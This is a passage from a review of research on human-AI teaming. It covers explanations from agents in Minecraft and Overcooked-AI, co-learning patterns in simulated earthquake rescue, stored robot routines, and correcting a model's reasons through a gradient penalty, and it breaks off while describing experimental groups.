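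In *The Utility of Explainable AI in Ad Hoc Human-Machine Teaming*, Paleja, Ghuy and colleagues (2021) ran such a test in the video game Minecraft. A person builds a house while an agent collects wood and stone, makes tools and planks, and leaves the surplus in a shared chest. The researchers wrote the agent's policy by hand as small decision trees. One tree estimates what the person is doing. Another uses that estimate, along with facts such as the amount of wood in the chest, to select the agent's next job.

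In the first experiment, 48 people each watched three episodes of about ten minutes, in random order. One episode had no explanation, one had status text such as "Chop Birch Wood", and one showed the decision trees with the active branches highlighted. Every two minutes the game stopped, the screen went blank, and the viewers answered three multiple-choice questions for each level of awareness.

| Level | Example of what viewers had to say | Status text, compared with no explanation | Tree, compared with no explanation |
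|---|---|---|---|
| Perception | How much wood is in the chest | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Comprehension | Whether the agent considers the wood in the chest when it decides | Better (p < 0.05) | Better (p < 0.001) |
| Projection | What the person should do to make the agent chop wood | No significant difference | Better (p < 0.05) |

Comprehension was also higher with the tree than with the status text (p < 0.05). Perception didn't improve, probably because all the viewers could already see the game from the agent's point of view in a separate window.

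These viewers had no house to build, so they could study the tree without being distracted from a task. The tree also contains the answers to many of the comprehension and projection questions, so someone who remembered the diagram well could have answered them without thinking much about the agent. The experiment therefore shows what people can get from each display when they have attention to spare.

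### Faster novices and slower experts

In the second experiment, 30 people with at least 20 hours' experience of Minecraft had to build the house themselves, which has four levels and 89 parts. Each person first built it alone, then three more times with the agent, once with each type of display, in random order. Paleja and colleagues told them that they were working with three different agents, although only the display changed. Half of the participants saw how the agent chose its jobs, and the other half also saw its guess about what they were doing.

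The times for building alone fell into two clusters, so the researchers labelled the 17 faster builders experts and the 13 slower ones novices.

| Group | Comparison | Effect on the time to build the house |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | Status text and no explanation | Faster with status text (p < 0.05) |
| Novices | Status text and tree | Faster with status text (p < 0.05) |
| Novices | Tree and no explanation | No significant difference |
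| Experts | Either explanation and no explanation | Slower with an explanation (p < 0.05) |
| Experts | Agent's choices alone, and choices plus its guess about the person | Slower with both (p < 0.05) |

The test statistics imply that the type of display accounted for about 30% of the variation in novices' times, after allowing for each person's own speed. Having an explanation accounted for about 12% of the variation in experts' times, a result that only just reached significance. Paleja and colleagues also split the participants into novices and experts after looking at their solo times, so the split needs confirmation in a new group. The "novices" were not beginners, and someone who had never played Minecraft might have found even the status text too much.

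Paleja and colleagues suspect that the agent, which they had tuned to be cooperative, already behaved much as experts expected, so reading about it hindered them more than it helped. The further slowdown with a fuller display fits this account. But the experiment recorded build times and questionnaire answers, not where people looked, so it doesn't show directly that the experts lost time by reading.

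Across both groups, people rated the agent with the tree as more intelligent than the one with no explanation and felt closer to it, even though the tree was not the fastest option for either group. Scores on a standard workload questionnaire showed no difference between the displays. A designer who asked people which agent they liked best would have given everyone the tree.

### Status messages in a fast kitchen

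Fernandes and Sardinha tested live explanations with an agent that had learned its policy, in Overcooked-AI, a faster game. They used HA² but trained a new manager, the network that picks its subtasks. They trained it by self-play for a kitchen with a long counter in the middle, where players often get in each other's way.

They first tried explaining every choice the manager made. Eight graduate students found the messages impossible to follow, and many of the messages reported switches that didn't matter to the partner. The researchers then limited the messages to four triggers, each with its own wording:

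- **Blocking.** The person is standing where the agent wants to go, or within one tile of its path. The agent says "Excuse me, I want to", followed by the subtask.
- **Critical path.** The agent picks a subtask that the soup depends on, such as adding the last onion. The message begins "I'll".
- **Distance.** The agent has walked a set number of tiles since its last message. The message begins "I'm going to".
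- **Subtask change.** The manager switches to a new subtask. The message begins "Now I'll".

The agent stayed silent for at least six seconds after each message, which allowed about 13 messages in an 80-second round. Some players read the messages in a bar at the bottom of the screen, where each message stayed for four seconds. Others heard the same words in a synthetic voice. The 38 participants each played four rounds.

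| | No messages (14 people) | Text (14 people) | Speech (10 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 125 | 113 | 116 |
| Improvement per round, in points | 4.6 | 8.0 | 11.2 |
| Rated bond with the agent, from 1 to 7 | 4.65 | 4.26 | 3.23 |

Taken together, the people who received messages scored 114, compared with 125 for those who did not (p = .136), but they improved faster, by 9.3 points per round against 4.6 (p = .087). Neither difference is statistically significant. The gap in scores is worth about half a soup. The study could reliably detect only large effects, so it can't rule out a modest benefit or a modest harm.

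Fernandes and Sardinha suggest that the messages may have helped people form a mental model of the agent sooner. But the players with messages may have improved faster because they started further behind. If each group improved steadily, the averages imply that players with messages went from about 100 points in the first round to 128 in the fourth, while those without went from about 118 to 132. The messages may have distracted people at first, or weaker players may have ended up in the groups with messages by chance. Most participants were also keen gamers, and the average self-rating for familiarity with video games was 8.1 out of 10. If they resembled the Minecraft experts, they had little to gain from status messages.

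The evidence for a difference in the bond ratings, which measure how far people felt that they and the agent had a working partnership, is much stronger. Of the 13 rating scales that Fernandes and Sardinha analysed, this was the only one with a significant difference after they corrected for the number of scales. Speech lowered the bond compared with both silence (p < .001) and text (p = .017), while text and silence did not differ significantly (p = .578). Several people in the text group hardly noticed the messages, and one, who was watching the middle of the screen, discovered them only in the last round. Text may therefore have harmed the bond less than speech partly because fewer people read it.

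### Announcing one subtask and doing another

Fernandes and Sardinha blame the lower bond on a gap between what the agent announced and what it did. This version of the game runs at ten steps per second, and the manager chooses a subtask at each step, so it makes about 60 choices between messages six seconds apart. Each message is faithful when the agent issues it, because it names the subtask directing the worker at that moment, but the listener takes "I'm going to get a dish" as a promise about the next few seconds.

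Even rare switches can leave many announced subtasks unfinished. Suppose a subtask takes three seconds, or 30 steps, and the manager has a 2% chance of switching at each step. The agent will then finish only 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of the subtasks it announces. Finishing 90% of them would require a chance of switching below about 0.35% per step.

One participant who read the text messages complained of the agent "saying it was going to do A and then did B or C", and began to watch its movements instead. Another, who heard the spoken messages, had expected to coordinate better with the agent over time, but scored 120 in every round and felt that it blocked them more and more. A silent agent with the same policy changes plans just as often, but it hasn't told its partner what it will do. On this account, speech did more harm than text because players couldn't overlook it.

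This account is plausible but untested, because Fernandes and Sardinha did not compare the agent with one that kept to its announced subtasks. Only ten people heard the voice, which came from each player's own browser, and Fernandes and Sardinha acknowledge that a poor voice could have lowered the ratings by itself.

The Minecraft experiment offers some indirect support. That agent finished each job before choosing another, so its status text stayed accurate until the job was done, and people felt closer to the agent with status text than to the one without (p < 0.05). The two studies differ in too many other ways for this to be conclusive. A direct test would pair people with an agent that either finishes each job or keeps switching, and that communicates by either text or speech. If speech lowers the bond because the agent abandons jobs it has announced, it should do so much less when the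 agent finishes them.

Fernandes and Sardinha recommend addressing this problem by making the agent commit for longer, but an agent that commits too early can be a worse partner. *Learning to Assist* (2026), a study of robots that work alongside people, calls premature commitment highly undesirable in collaboration. In one of the settings it tested, the robot generates new actions frequently to reduce false starts. HA² also scored better in its designers' tests when the manager chose at every step.

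*Proactive AI* (2026) summarises two classic accounts, by philosophers and computer scientists, of the same tension in human planning. Michael Bratman and colleagues treat plans as partial commitments, which save a person from constantly deciding everything afresh. Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque formally define when a change in beliefs allows an agent to drop a goal. A kitchen agent could follow a simple version of this by keeping an announced subtask unless its partner had already done it or it had become impossible, and telling its partner whenever it dropped one. A designer who can't change the policy could hold back a message unless the manager strongly favours one subtask over the others. That would leave the agent's play unchanged and might spare its partner some of the false announcements.

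### Channel, length and timing

*Auditory Preemption Versus Multiple Resources* (Wickens, Dixon and Seppelt, 2005) helps explain why players missed the text but not the voice. In its experiment, 36 students simulated steering a vehicle by using a joystick to keep a moving cursor on target. About every ten seconds, they heard a phone number of four, seven or ten digits, or saw one on a screen, and had to say it aloud.

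When the text was right beside the tracking display, students responded faster to spoken numbers than to written ones (0.62 seconds against 0.90), but their tracking error was 10% larger while answering the spoken ones. When the text was 15 degrees or more away, speech was better for both tasks. Moving the text from beside the display to 45 degrees away, where people had to turn their heads, raised the tracking error by 70%. Speech therefore works well for people who are looking elsewhere, but it disturbs continuous work more than text placed right beside that work. Fernandes and Sardinha kept their text at the bottom of the screen, so their study doesn't show how well text would have worked beside the agent.

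The extra disruption from speech did not grow with the length of the number. Wickens and colleagues conclude that it came from the sudden shift of attention when the message began, rather than from the effort of holding the digits in memory. If status messages work the same way, an agent may disturb its partner less with one slightly longer message than with two short ones. *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments* (2025) recommends explanations of two to three seconds under time pressure, with more detail once things calm down. This advice is sensible, but it comes from a proposed framework, not a test of different lengths.

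*Gap the (Theory of) Mind* (Amitai, Mirsky and Amir, 2025) tested the effect of letting people ask for information only when they want it, with 279 participants. Each person walked to one of four stations, and an agent had to work out which one from their movements and bring the right tool. One group never saw which stations the agent had not yet ruled out, a second always did, and a third could press a button to check. The number of moves was practically the same in all three groups (p = .965), and workload did not differ significantly (p = .235).

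Time spent reading can't explain this result, because the score counted moves, not seconds. In their comments, 49% of the participants who always saw the agent's guesses described deliberately trying to influence it, so the display may have changed their strategy without improving it. That figure is only a rough guide, because Amitai and colleagues used ChatGPT to sort the comments and had one author check the results. The display showed what the agent believed about the person, not what it was about to do.

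People gain more from an explanation when the agent makes a recommendation and waits for their decision, because reading the explanation is then part of their job. The National Academies describe a 2016 study by Mercado and colleagues in which operators had to accept or reject an agent's recommendations. Showing operators the agent's reasoning raised correct acceptances by 11% and correct rejections by 12%. Also showing them how uncertain the agent was raised correct rejections by a further 14% but correct acceptances by only 2%.

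These results support some design choices better than others:

| Choice | A reasonable starting point | What rests on evidence | What is inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audience | Status text for newcomers, with a way to turn it off | Novices built faster with it, and experts built slower with explanations | Experts will turn it off, although they rate explained agents highly |
| Channel | Text close to where the person is looking, and speech if they look elsewhere | The effects of speech and distance in the tracking task | The same holds for messages that need no reply |
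| Length | A short phrase | Novices did better with a phrase than with a tree | Two to three seconds is the right limit |
| Frequency | Few messages, at moments when the person can act on them | Pilot players could not follow constant messages | These four triggers and a six-second pause are the right ones |
| Commitment | Announce only what the agent will probably finish | Speech lowered the bond with an agent that often switched subtasks | The switching caused the drop, and commitment would prevent it |
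| Reasons | Before a decision that can wait, or after the action | Operators judged recommendations better when they saw the reasoning | Reasons given after a fast task improve the next attempt |

Researchers disagree most about whether agents should explain themselves during the work or before and after it. Endsley and others argue that live information matters more when agents keep learning, because a mental model formed in earlier training may no longer fit. Christopher Miller replied in 2021 that people in demanding military settings have no attention left to evaluate an agent while they work, so it should explain itself in briefings beforehand or reviews afterwards. The National Academies committee leaves this as an open research question. It thinks people in fast situations decide mainly from the live display, while explanations improve the mental model they bring to the next situation.

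## Building teaching and reflection into the shared task

A live message mainly helps a person with the next few seconds of work. To help partners learn something that lasts, a designer can plan occasions for them to teach each other and to think about what happened. In *Design patterns for human-AI co-learning*, Schoonderwoerd, van Zoelen and colleagues (2022) call such a planned exchange a learning design pattern. They adapted the idea from architects and interface designers, who use design patterns to record solutions to recurring problems.

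Each pattern sets out when to use it, what the partners do, what each must be able to do, and the likely benefits and drawbacks. In one pattern, a person who doesn't understand something the robot has just done asks for an "action report", and the robot shows the beliefs and goals behind its action. This should help the person understand the robot, but it interrupts the work, and the person may draw the wrong conclusion from the report.

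In *Design and Effects of Co-Learning in Human-AI Teams* (2025), van den Bosch, van Zoelen and colleagues call this intentional learning. They contrast it with emergent learning, which happens during the work as each partner notices what the other does and what results. The players who found they could make a robot lift a rock by standing on it learned this way. Eight players of that game never adapted to the robot, so planned teaching might help people who don't pick up a partner's habits on their own.

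### What the task has to provide

A pattern can't achieve much if the partners have nothing to learn from each other. Drawing on earlier research on teamwork, van den Bosch and colleagues set out what the task needs:

- The partners depend on each other. Some jobs are impossible alone, and others go better with help.
- Each partner lacks knowledge that the other has, so both have a reason to teach and to learn.
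- The same kind of problem comes up several times, because people rarely adapt at the first opportunity.
- The workload is moderate. Under heavy load, people concentrate on their own job and stop watching their partner.
- The partners have time to reflect. People can change what they do on the spot without working out why it helped, and then they may not know when to do it again.

This is sensible advice, but the experiments below didn't vary these conditions, so they don't show which ones matter most. The patterns may also make it harder to keep the workload moderate, because they give people more to read and do.

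### Teaching a robot to recheck buildings

Schoonderwoerd and colleagues tested two patterns in the rescue experiment mentioned earlier, where people's understanding of a robot improved but the team's performance did not. On a computer screen, a person and a robot searched an area for earthquake victims. Only the robot could clear rubble from an entrance, and only the person could treat the wounded. A researcher in another room secretly controlled the robot, following a written protocol. This method, called Wizard-of-Oz, let the researchers study a robot that could explain itself and take instruction without building one.

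The analysis covers 31 people:

1. In the first run, a second earthquake hit partway through. The person knew that the team now had to recheck the nearby buildings, but the robot didn't know this and carried on as before.
2. Sixteen people then used both patterns, while the other 15 went straight on to the second run. The pattern group began with an action report, which showed what the robot had believed and intended when it ignored the earthquake.
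3. They then taught the robot by completing a rule that began "if an earthquake hits", using concepts from the robot's own vocabulary. The screen displayed how the new rule would change the robot's plans. Thirteen people wrote a correct rule.
4. In the second run there was another earthquake, and this time the robot rechecked the affected buildings.

After the first run, about a third of all participants correctly explained how the robot had responded to the earthquake. After the second, all 16 people in the pattern group did, compared with six of the 15 others. The groups did not differ significantly in recalling which building the robot had gone to (15 of 16 against 12 of 15), so the patterns seem to have helped people interpret the robot's behaviour more than notice it. Some of the gain may come from vocabulary, because the pattern group's answers used terms from the action report.

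Both groups finished faster and saved more victims in the second run, but the patterns gave no measurable advantage. Teaching could not improve the team's results, because the researcher followed the same protocol for everyone, so the robot rechecked the buildings whether the person had taught it a correct rule, a wrong one or nothing. The robot also no longer had a fault that someone who understood the robot could work around.

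Schoonderwoerd and colleagues acknowledge that the robot could not take in the rule. They suggest that performance may also have failed to improve because the earthquake was a small part of the task and many people treated the robot as a tool rather than a partner. Whatever the reason, the experiment supports the claim that patterns improve understanding more strongly than the claim that better understanding does not improve performance.

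The study also shows how easily people can believe that their teaching worked. Nine people in the pattern group said the robot had improved, compared with two in the other group, although it had improved equally for both. Four people in the pattern group attributed the robot's behaviour to the rule they had added, although the rule had no effect on it.

### Adding explanations, requests and questions to behaviour

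For the 2025 experiment, van den Bosch and colleagues had a program control the robot. A person and the robot again searched for earthquake victims and carried them to a command post. The task contained four lessons, two for each partner to teach:

| Lesson | Who knows it at the start | How that partner can show it without words |
|---|---|---|
| Shelter in a doorway before an earthquake | Robot | Stands in a doorway |
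| It takes two to remove a jammed door | Robot | Moves back and forth in front of the door |
| Mud slows you down | Person | Walks around the mud |
| It takes two to carry a severely wounded victim | Person | Stands still beside the victim |

The researchers randomly assigned 22 people to a group that had only these behavioural cues and 23 to a group that also had three learning design patterns. In the first pattern, a partner explains its behaviour. In the second, a partner asks the other to do something specific, and in the third, headquarters asks the person a question to make them reflect. Everyone watched an instruction video, worked through two training areas with two lessons each, and then searched a final area that included all four lessons.

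### Why the robot stood in the doorway

The earthquake lesson shows how the patterns work. Anyone caught away from a doorway moved slowly for a while, and a red cross appeared on their character. The robot could tell when an earthquake was coming, but the person didn't know this. The episode unfolded as follows:

1. Shortly before the earthquake, the robot went to the nearest entrance and stood still. Both groups could see this.
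2. If someone in the pattern group had not taken shelter about five seconds later, the robot sent an explanation: "I am taking shelter for an upcoming earthquake."
3. If they still had not moved after another five seconds, it made a request: "Can you walk to the nearest doorway?"
4. After a further five seconds, headquarters pointed out that the robot was standing still in the doorway and asked, "Why is it doing that?"

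The messages stopped once the person responded. People who had only the cue often misread it. Many thought the robot in the doorway was "doing nothing". Eleven said the screen shaking was the warning, but the shaking was the earthquake itself, and by then it was too late. Others thought they had to shelter at the command post, when any doorway would have done.

A robot standing in a doorway looks the same whether it is idle, waiting for its partner or sheltering, which is the same problem as with the warehouse robot that skipped an aisle. The earthquake that follows is a clue to what the robot in the doorway was doing, but only for someone who remembers where it was standing just before.

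By contrast, almost everyone in both groups learned to help the robot with jammed doors. The robot moved back and forth in front of the door, the person came over, and the two lifted it away. People probably learned this more easily because the right response was obvious and they saw the result immediately. Someone who shelters successfully sees nothing happen to them, so they get much less confirmation that they did the right thing. A designer could therefore save explanations for cues that people are likely to misread.

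### What people learned

Afterwards, people answered a questionnaire about each lesson. The figures below come from the paper's tables, because some numbers in its text differ. A fair reading also depends on whether the messages had already given the pattern group the answer.

| What people had to know | Cues only | Cues and patterns | Had a message given the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to tell that an earthquake is coming | 8 of 22 | 18 of 23 | Yes |
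| Where the robot goes before an earthquake | 12 of 22 | 23 of 23 | Yes |
| Where to stand themselves | 9 of 22 | 20 of 23 | Yes |
| When the red cross appears | 3 of 22 | 11 of 20 | No |
| What happens after the red cross appears | 12 of 22 | 13 of 20 | No |
| That mud had slowed the robot down | 7 of 22 | 15 of 23 | Yes |
| That the robot would walk through mud at first | 8 of 21 | 13 of 21 | No |

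The pattern group did significantly better on all four questions whose answers had appeared in a message. The difference was clearest for forecasting an earthquake, with 78% correct against 36% (p = .005). But someone could answer correctly by remembering that the robot had announced an earthquake, without having learned to read its behaviour. That might be enough in a real rescue, and telling people a fact is an efficient way to teach it, but these results are weaker evidence that the patterns helped people understand their partner.

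The question about when the red cross appears is a better test of understanding. No message mentioned the cross, so people had to work out that it appeared when they failed to shelter in time. The pattern group did much better here too (p = .005). Three people in that group had not noticed the cross. If the three missing answers are theirs and are counted as wrong, the result is still 11 of 23 correct against 3 of 22. The difference was not significant on the other two questions that no message had answered.

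One of these tested whether people understood that the robot could learn. The researchers asked them to draw the route it would have taken when the team first met, before anyone had taught it about mud. More people in the pattern group correctly drew a route through the mud, but with groups this small the difference could be due to chance (p = .108). When asked for the robot's route at the end, 14 of 44 people still gave one through the mud, and the groups did about equally well.

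The patterns made no difference to whether people noticed that the robot did not know how to carry severely wounded victims. According to the table, 14 people in each group had noticed. The text gives eight and nine, but these are the numbers who had *not* noticed.

Van den Bosch and colleagues found that participants constantly invented explanations where they had none. One saw the robot walk through mud and assumed that it was allowed to, while humans were not. Another saw no need to warn the robot, assuming it would avoid mud without being told. Someone who believes the robot is allowed to walk through mud has no reason to teach it to go around. The researchers recommend teaching people to test such assumptions.

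### More effort, but little improvement in performance

Learning came with a higher mental load, which the pattern group rated at 9.74 on average on a scale from 0 to 20, compared with 6.64 for the cues-only group. Both ratings are moderate, and many people found the task easy, but the pattern group's rating is about 50% higher. The pattern group also reported paying more attention to the robot's messages, though not to its behaviour. If messages draw attention away from behaviour in a harder task, they could interfere with the emergent learning they are meant to supplement.

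The patterns did not change how fluent people found the collaboration, how much they trusted the robot or how strongly they felt like a team. The questionnaire may have missed some differences, because most people filled it in quickly after the task and rarely used the ends of the scales.

The only significant difference in performance was in earthquake hits, which averaged 8.5 in the pattern group and about 11 in the cues-only group. The program triggered only two earthquakes in a run, after the second and fourth rescues, so one earthquake probably counted as several hits. The pattern group and its robots also made fewer moves through mud, but these differences were not significant. Every team rescued all the victims, so the groups could not be compared on that measure.

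Even the reduction in hits may not result from learning. The robot asked people in the pattern group to walk to a doorway if they had not already done so. Someone could always obey this request and avoid the earthquakes without understanding anything about them. To tell learning from obedience, researchers would have to turn the messages off and see whether people still took shelter.

### What the experiment leaves open

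The researchers gave people all three patterns together, so the results don't show whether the explanation, the request or the question caused the effect. Comparing people within the pattern group wouldn't settle this, because the messages came in a fixed order and stopped when someone responded. The people who received all three were therefore those who had been slowest to respond. The question from headquarters would look harmful because it went to people who were struggling.

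Researchers could solve this by giving different groups one pattern each, but they would need many more people. Suppose 78% of people can forecast an earthquake with all three patterns, and 60% can with explanations alone. An experiment would need about 100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

The robot's side of the co-learning was scripted. If the person stood beside a severely wounded victim for long enough, the robot came to help, and after they had carried one victim together, it was programmed to treat the job as one for two. Almost everyone taught it this, with or without the patterns. Van den Bosch and colleagues describe the experiment as a study of human learning and a first step towards studying both partners. A robot that really learned could have drawn the wrong lesson, such as to help whenever a person stands still.

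The experiment also provides little evidence about how people prefer to teach. In the pattern group, 12 of 23 people said they had sent the robot a message about carrying victims. The paper's table counts three explanations and eight requests for help, but its text reverses these numbers. Five people in the cues-only group also reported sending such messages, although the design was supposed to let them communicate only through their behaviour. Four of the five couldn't remember what kind of message they had sent, so their memories may be unreliable.

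### Whether learning comes before performance

Van den Bosch and colleagues reply that performance may take longer to improve than understanding. They cite a 1992 paper by Schmidt and Bjork to support the point that the effort of learning does not always bring immediate benefits. On this view, the higher mental load is a sign that people were still learning, and longer training would have led to better results.

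This is plausible, since the experiment was short and people had only a few chances to use each lesson. But the load would also be higher if the messages merely gave people more to read. Supporting the reply would take evidence from a later session, when the two explanations predict different results.

Suppose both groups return a week later and search a new area with no messages. The pattern group's extra load should be gone in any case, but the group should perform better than the other only if the patterns had produced lasting learning. If the messages had only been extra reading, both groups should perform the same. The researchers could also change the cue, for example by having the robot shelter under an arch. People who had learned only that a robot in a doorway means an earthquake would miss the new cue, while people who understood that the robot could sense earthquakes might recognise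 it.

*Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends long-term evaluation of whether the agent retains corrections, whether the person's understanding carries over to new situations, whether the partnership adapts when goals or team members change, and how much work it takes to correct the agent. Simulated partners can help researchers find failures beforehand, but they can't show what people learn. Testing the agent's learning would require a robot that acts on what people teach it, including their mistakes. Researchers could then answer the 2022 experiment's question, because teams in which the person wrote a correct rule should do better than those in which the person wrote a wrong one.

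### Reflecting after the task

Headquarters asked its question when an earthquake was about to hit, which was a bad time for reflection. Both experiments led the researchers to recommend after-action reviews, in which partners go over a finished task and explain to each other what they did. The 2022 patterns were similar to such reviews, because people used them in a pause between two runs. This timing may partly explain why everyone in the pattern group understood the robot afterwards, but no experiment has compared using the same pattern during and after the work.

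Hamouche, Dettling and colleagues (2026), in *A Methodical Approach to AI-Supported Human Learning in Complex Task Environments*, suggest what a review could contain for operators of power grids, railways and air traffic control. They use the educational theorist David Kolb's model of learning from experience, which has four phases:

| Phase | What the AI could do for an operator |
|---|---|
| Have an experience | Show how current disruptions are connected |
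| Reflect on it | Replay a conflict on the network and highlight the signs that led up to it |
| Form a general idea | Encourage the operator to write an if-then rule |
| Try the idea out | Provide a simulation where the operator can test it safely |

The AI could also compare the operator's prediction with what happened, and ask which signs had led them to expect something else. Hamouche and colleagues propose this as a design aid but have not yet tested it. It highlights a gap in the earlier experiments. In 2022, people formed a rule but could not try it out because the robot ignored it. In 2025, headquarters asked people to reflect, but nobody asked them to state a rule or gave them a safe place to test one.

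A review is more useful if the partners can keep its conclusions. In an experiment for her thesis, van Zoelen let people write down a way of working that had emerged between them and a learning agent, and share it with the agent so that it could do its part when the same situation came up again. These teams improved more over time than teams without the tool, though not in more complex situations. People also rated the collaboration much more highly. But many began to use the tool to direct the agent, so the partners no longer adapted to each other. Better communication may therefore improve results by turning co-learning back into supervision.

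Lessons on paper can also outlast the team. Kim, van Zoelen and Neerincx (2026), in *Improving Human-Robot Teamwork in Urban Search and Rescue Through Episodic Memory*, collected 209 routines that earlier players of the rock-clearing game had recorded. They grouped similar routines with a neural network, picked the group with the highest success rate, and chose its most typical member. It tells the robot to pick up a large rock from the top of the pile and drop it on the right side of the field. They loaded this one routine into the robot's memory before it met 20 new partners, each of whom played eight rounds. They then compared the results with those of an earlier study in which the robot started with no routine:

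| Rounds | Rescued, with routine | Rescued, without | Harm to victim, with routine | Harm to victim, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 67.5% | 32.1% | 260 | 400 |
| 5–6 | 22.5% | 14.3% | 495 | 467 |
| 7–8 | 7.5% | 24.4% | 1,035 | 423 |
| All | 41.3% | 25.7% | 513 | 422 |

The largest gain came in the first round, where teams with the routine rescued the victim 55% of the time and the earlier teams never did. In the last two rounds, the routine seems to have done more harm than good. The later rounds include a brown rock that can make a rescue impossible if the team puts it in the wrong place, and the routine doesn't cover this rock.

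One group came from an earlier study, so Kim and colleagues did not assign people to the two conditions at random. They also didn't compare the chosen routine with a different one. The chosen routine contains no human action, so the early gain may come from a more active robot rather than from anything the earlier teams had learned about working together.

People can inspect a written routine, which they can't do with a change in a neural network's weights. Kim and colleagues suggest that operators could review a routine before a mission and revise it or turn it off. To do this well, they would need to know why the routine works. The record includes when to move a large rock and where to put it, but not why that is safe, so an operator who had never seen the brown rock would have no reason to add an exception for it.

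## Letting people correct the agent through its explanations

If a person can't respond to an agent's explanation, only the person can learn from it. Paleja, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *Designs for Enabling Collaboration in Human-Machine Teaming via Interactive and Explainable Systems*, show this problem in the ring-shaped kitchen of Overcooked-AI, where passing ingredients across the middle counter is an efficient strategy. When a person tried this with an agent trained by Carroll and colleagues, the agent froze for about 80% of the remaining time and the team scored 0. When the person stopped trying and the two worked separately, they scored 40. An explanation could have helped the person see that the agent didn't know this strategy, but it wouldn't have taught the agent to use the counter.

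Co-learning therefore needs a way for the person to give the agent feedback. Teso, Stammer and colleagues (2022) argue in *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* that explanations can provide one, because people who understand a model's reasons can give feedback on them. *AI, Meet Human* (2024), a survey, adds that both partners must be able to understand whatever they exchange, and that the machine must be able to incorporate the person's changes. Few systems support learning in both directions. In *Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, Moghaddam and Alipour (2026) found that people and AI adapted to each other in only seven of the 50 works they reviewed.

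### Marking a wrong reason

In explanatory interactive learning, a person corrects a model's reasons as well as its answers. Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, describe the following cycle:

1. A program selects an example that the model could learn a lot from.
2. The model predicts a label, and the program highlights the features that most affected the prediction.
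3. The person checks both. If the label is wrong, they supply the right one. If the label is right but the reason is wrong, they mark the features that should not have mattered.
4. The program turns these marks into training material and retrains the model.
5. The cycle repeats until the model is good enough or the person runs out of time.

Ordinary correction misses a right answer given for the wrong reason, as when a robot avoids a wet aisle because it is that aisle, not because it is wet. Schramowski and colleagues found this in a network that detected a fungal disease in sugar beet. They had photographed discs of healthy and infected leaves on agar, a nutrient jelly. The network was 99% accurate with images that recorded many wavelengths of light. But the highlights showed that it identified infected samples mainly by the agar, which reflected light differently under infected leaves,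 so the network would be of little use in a field.

A biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason, so the researchers marked everything outside the leaf in every image and retrained the network. It then relied on the leaf, often on the disease spots. Accuracy fell to 95% on the original kind of image but rose on images whose background the researchers had replaced with a uniform value. It rose from 81% to 87% with one value, and from 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 82% with another.

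The same correction worked less well on ordinary colour photographs, where the network never fully stopped using the background. Schramowski and colleagues attribute this to the lack of information about the leaf in those photographs. Correcting a model's reasons helps most when its data contain the information it should use instead.

### How training penalises a marked feature

The program can discourage a wrong reason by adding a penalty to the loss, the quantity that training minimises. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017) introduced this penalty in *Right for the Right Reasons*, and Schramowski and colleagues adapted it as follows:

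L = −Σ c(k) y(n,k) log ŷ(n,k) + λ₁ Σ [A(n,d) × ∂/∂h(n,d) Σ c(k) log ŷ(n,k)]² + λ₂ Σ θ(i)²

- **Right answers.** The first term is the usual measure of error. For image n, y(n,k) is 1 if k is the correct label and 0 otherwise, and ŷ(n,k) is the probability that the network gives to that label. The factor c(k) compensates for labels with few examples.
- **Right reasons.** A(n,d) is 1 if the person marked part d of the image as irrelevant and 0 if not. The derivative measures how much the prediction would change if the network's internal signal for that part, h(n,d), changed slightly. The term is therefore large when a marked part has a strong influence.
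- **Small weights.** The last term keeps all the network's adjustable numbers, θ, from growing too large.

λ₁ and λ₂ determine how much the penalties count. Ross and colleagues recommend choosing λ₁ so that the terms for right answers and right reasons are similar in size.

A model with two features shows the effect. Suppose x₁ is 1 if the leaf has spots, x₂ is 1 if the agar is discoloured, and the model predicts disease with the score w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In training, every diseased leaf has both features and every healthy leaf has neither, so the data can't show which one matters. The person marks the agar. In a linear model, the influence of the agar is simply its weight, w₂. With squared error in place of the logarithm, training on a diseased leaf minimises

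(1 − w₁ − w₂)² + λ₁w₂² + λ₂(w₁² + w₂²)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives w₂/w₁ = λ₂/(λ₁ + λ₂). With λ₂ at 0.01, the results are:

| | No penalty (λ₁ = 0) | λ₁ = 0.09 | λ₁ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the spots, w₁ | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.98 |
| Weight on the agar, w₂ | 0.50 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Score for a diseased leaf in training | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The training score hardly changes, but the model now scores new leaves differently. Its score for a spotted leaf on clean agar rises from 0.50 to 0.98, and its score for a healthy leaf on discoloured agar falls from 0.50 to 0.01.

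The penalty requires a model whose derivatives a program can calculate, while counterexamples work with any model. To make a counterexample, the program copies the example, changes the marked feature at random and keeps the label, which trains the model not to rely on that feature. Schramowski and colleagues tested both methods on pictures of clothing with a small patch in one corner. The patch's shade indicated the label in training but was random in the test. Without corrections, the model got 48% of the test pictures right. One counterexample per training picture raised this to 82%, and either three counterexamples per picture or the penalty raised it to 85%. These corrections came from a simulated person who never made a mistake or missed a wrong feature.

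People seem to care whether an AI gets its answers for the right reasons. Schramowski and colleagues had 106 people watch an AI appear to learn a simple rule about black-and-white images. Some saw highlights that eventually matched the wrong rule, and they trusted the AI less even when all its answers were right. Participants only watched, so the study doesn't show how well people correct such mistakes. Explanations may be meaningless early in training, when the model has learned very little, so *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (2018) recommends showing them only after some initial rounds.

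All these models label images. A designer could train a policy network with the same penalty, but the person would have to judge which features should matter at each moment of a task. When a separate, simpler model supplies the explanation, correcting that model doesn't automatically change the agent. *The Challenge of Crafting Intelligible Intelligence* (2018) discusses the need to map such corrections back into the original model. An interpretable policy avoids this problem because it serves as its own explanation, so correcting the explanation changes the agent directly.

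### Rewriting the agent between rounds

Paleja and colleagues tested this in Overcooked-AI with agents controlled by small decision trees. An agent follows yes-or-no questions about 13 facts, such as what each player is holding, to an endpoint that sets the probability of each action, such as "get an onion". The researchers trained trees with 256 endpoints, then removed redundant and impossible branches, leaving only two or three endpoints. People could expand a tree to 16 endpoints and change its questions, actions and probabilities.

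The 50 participants, ten per group, played four rounds in each of two kitchens, and the researchers told them to aim for the highest score in the last round. The groups differed in what happened between rounds:

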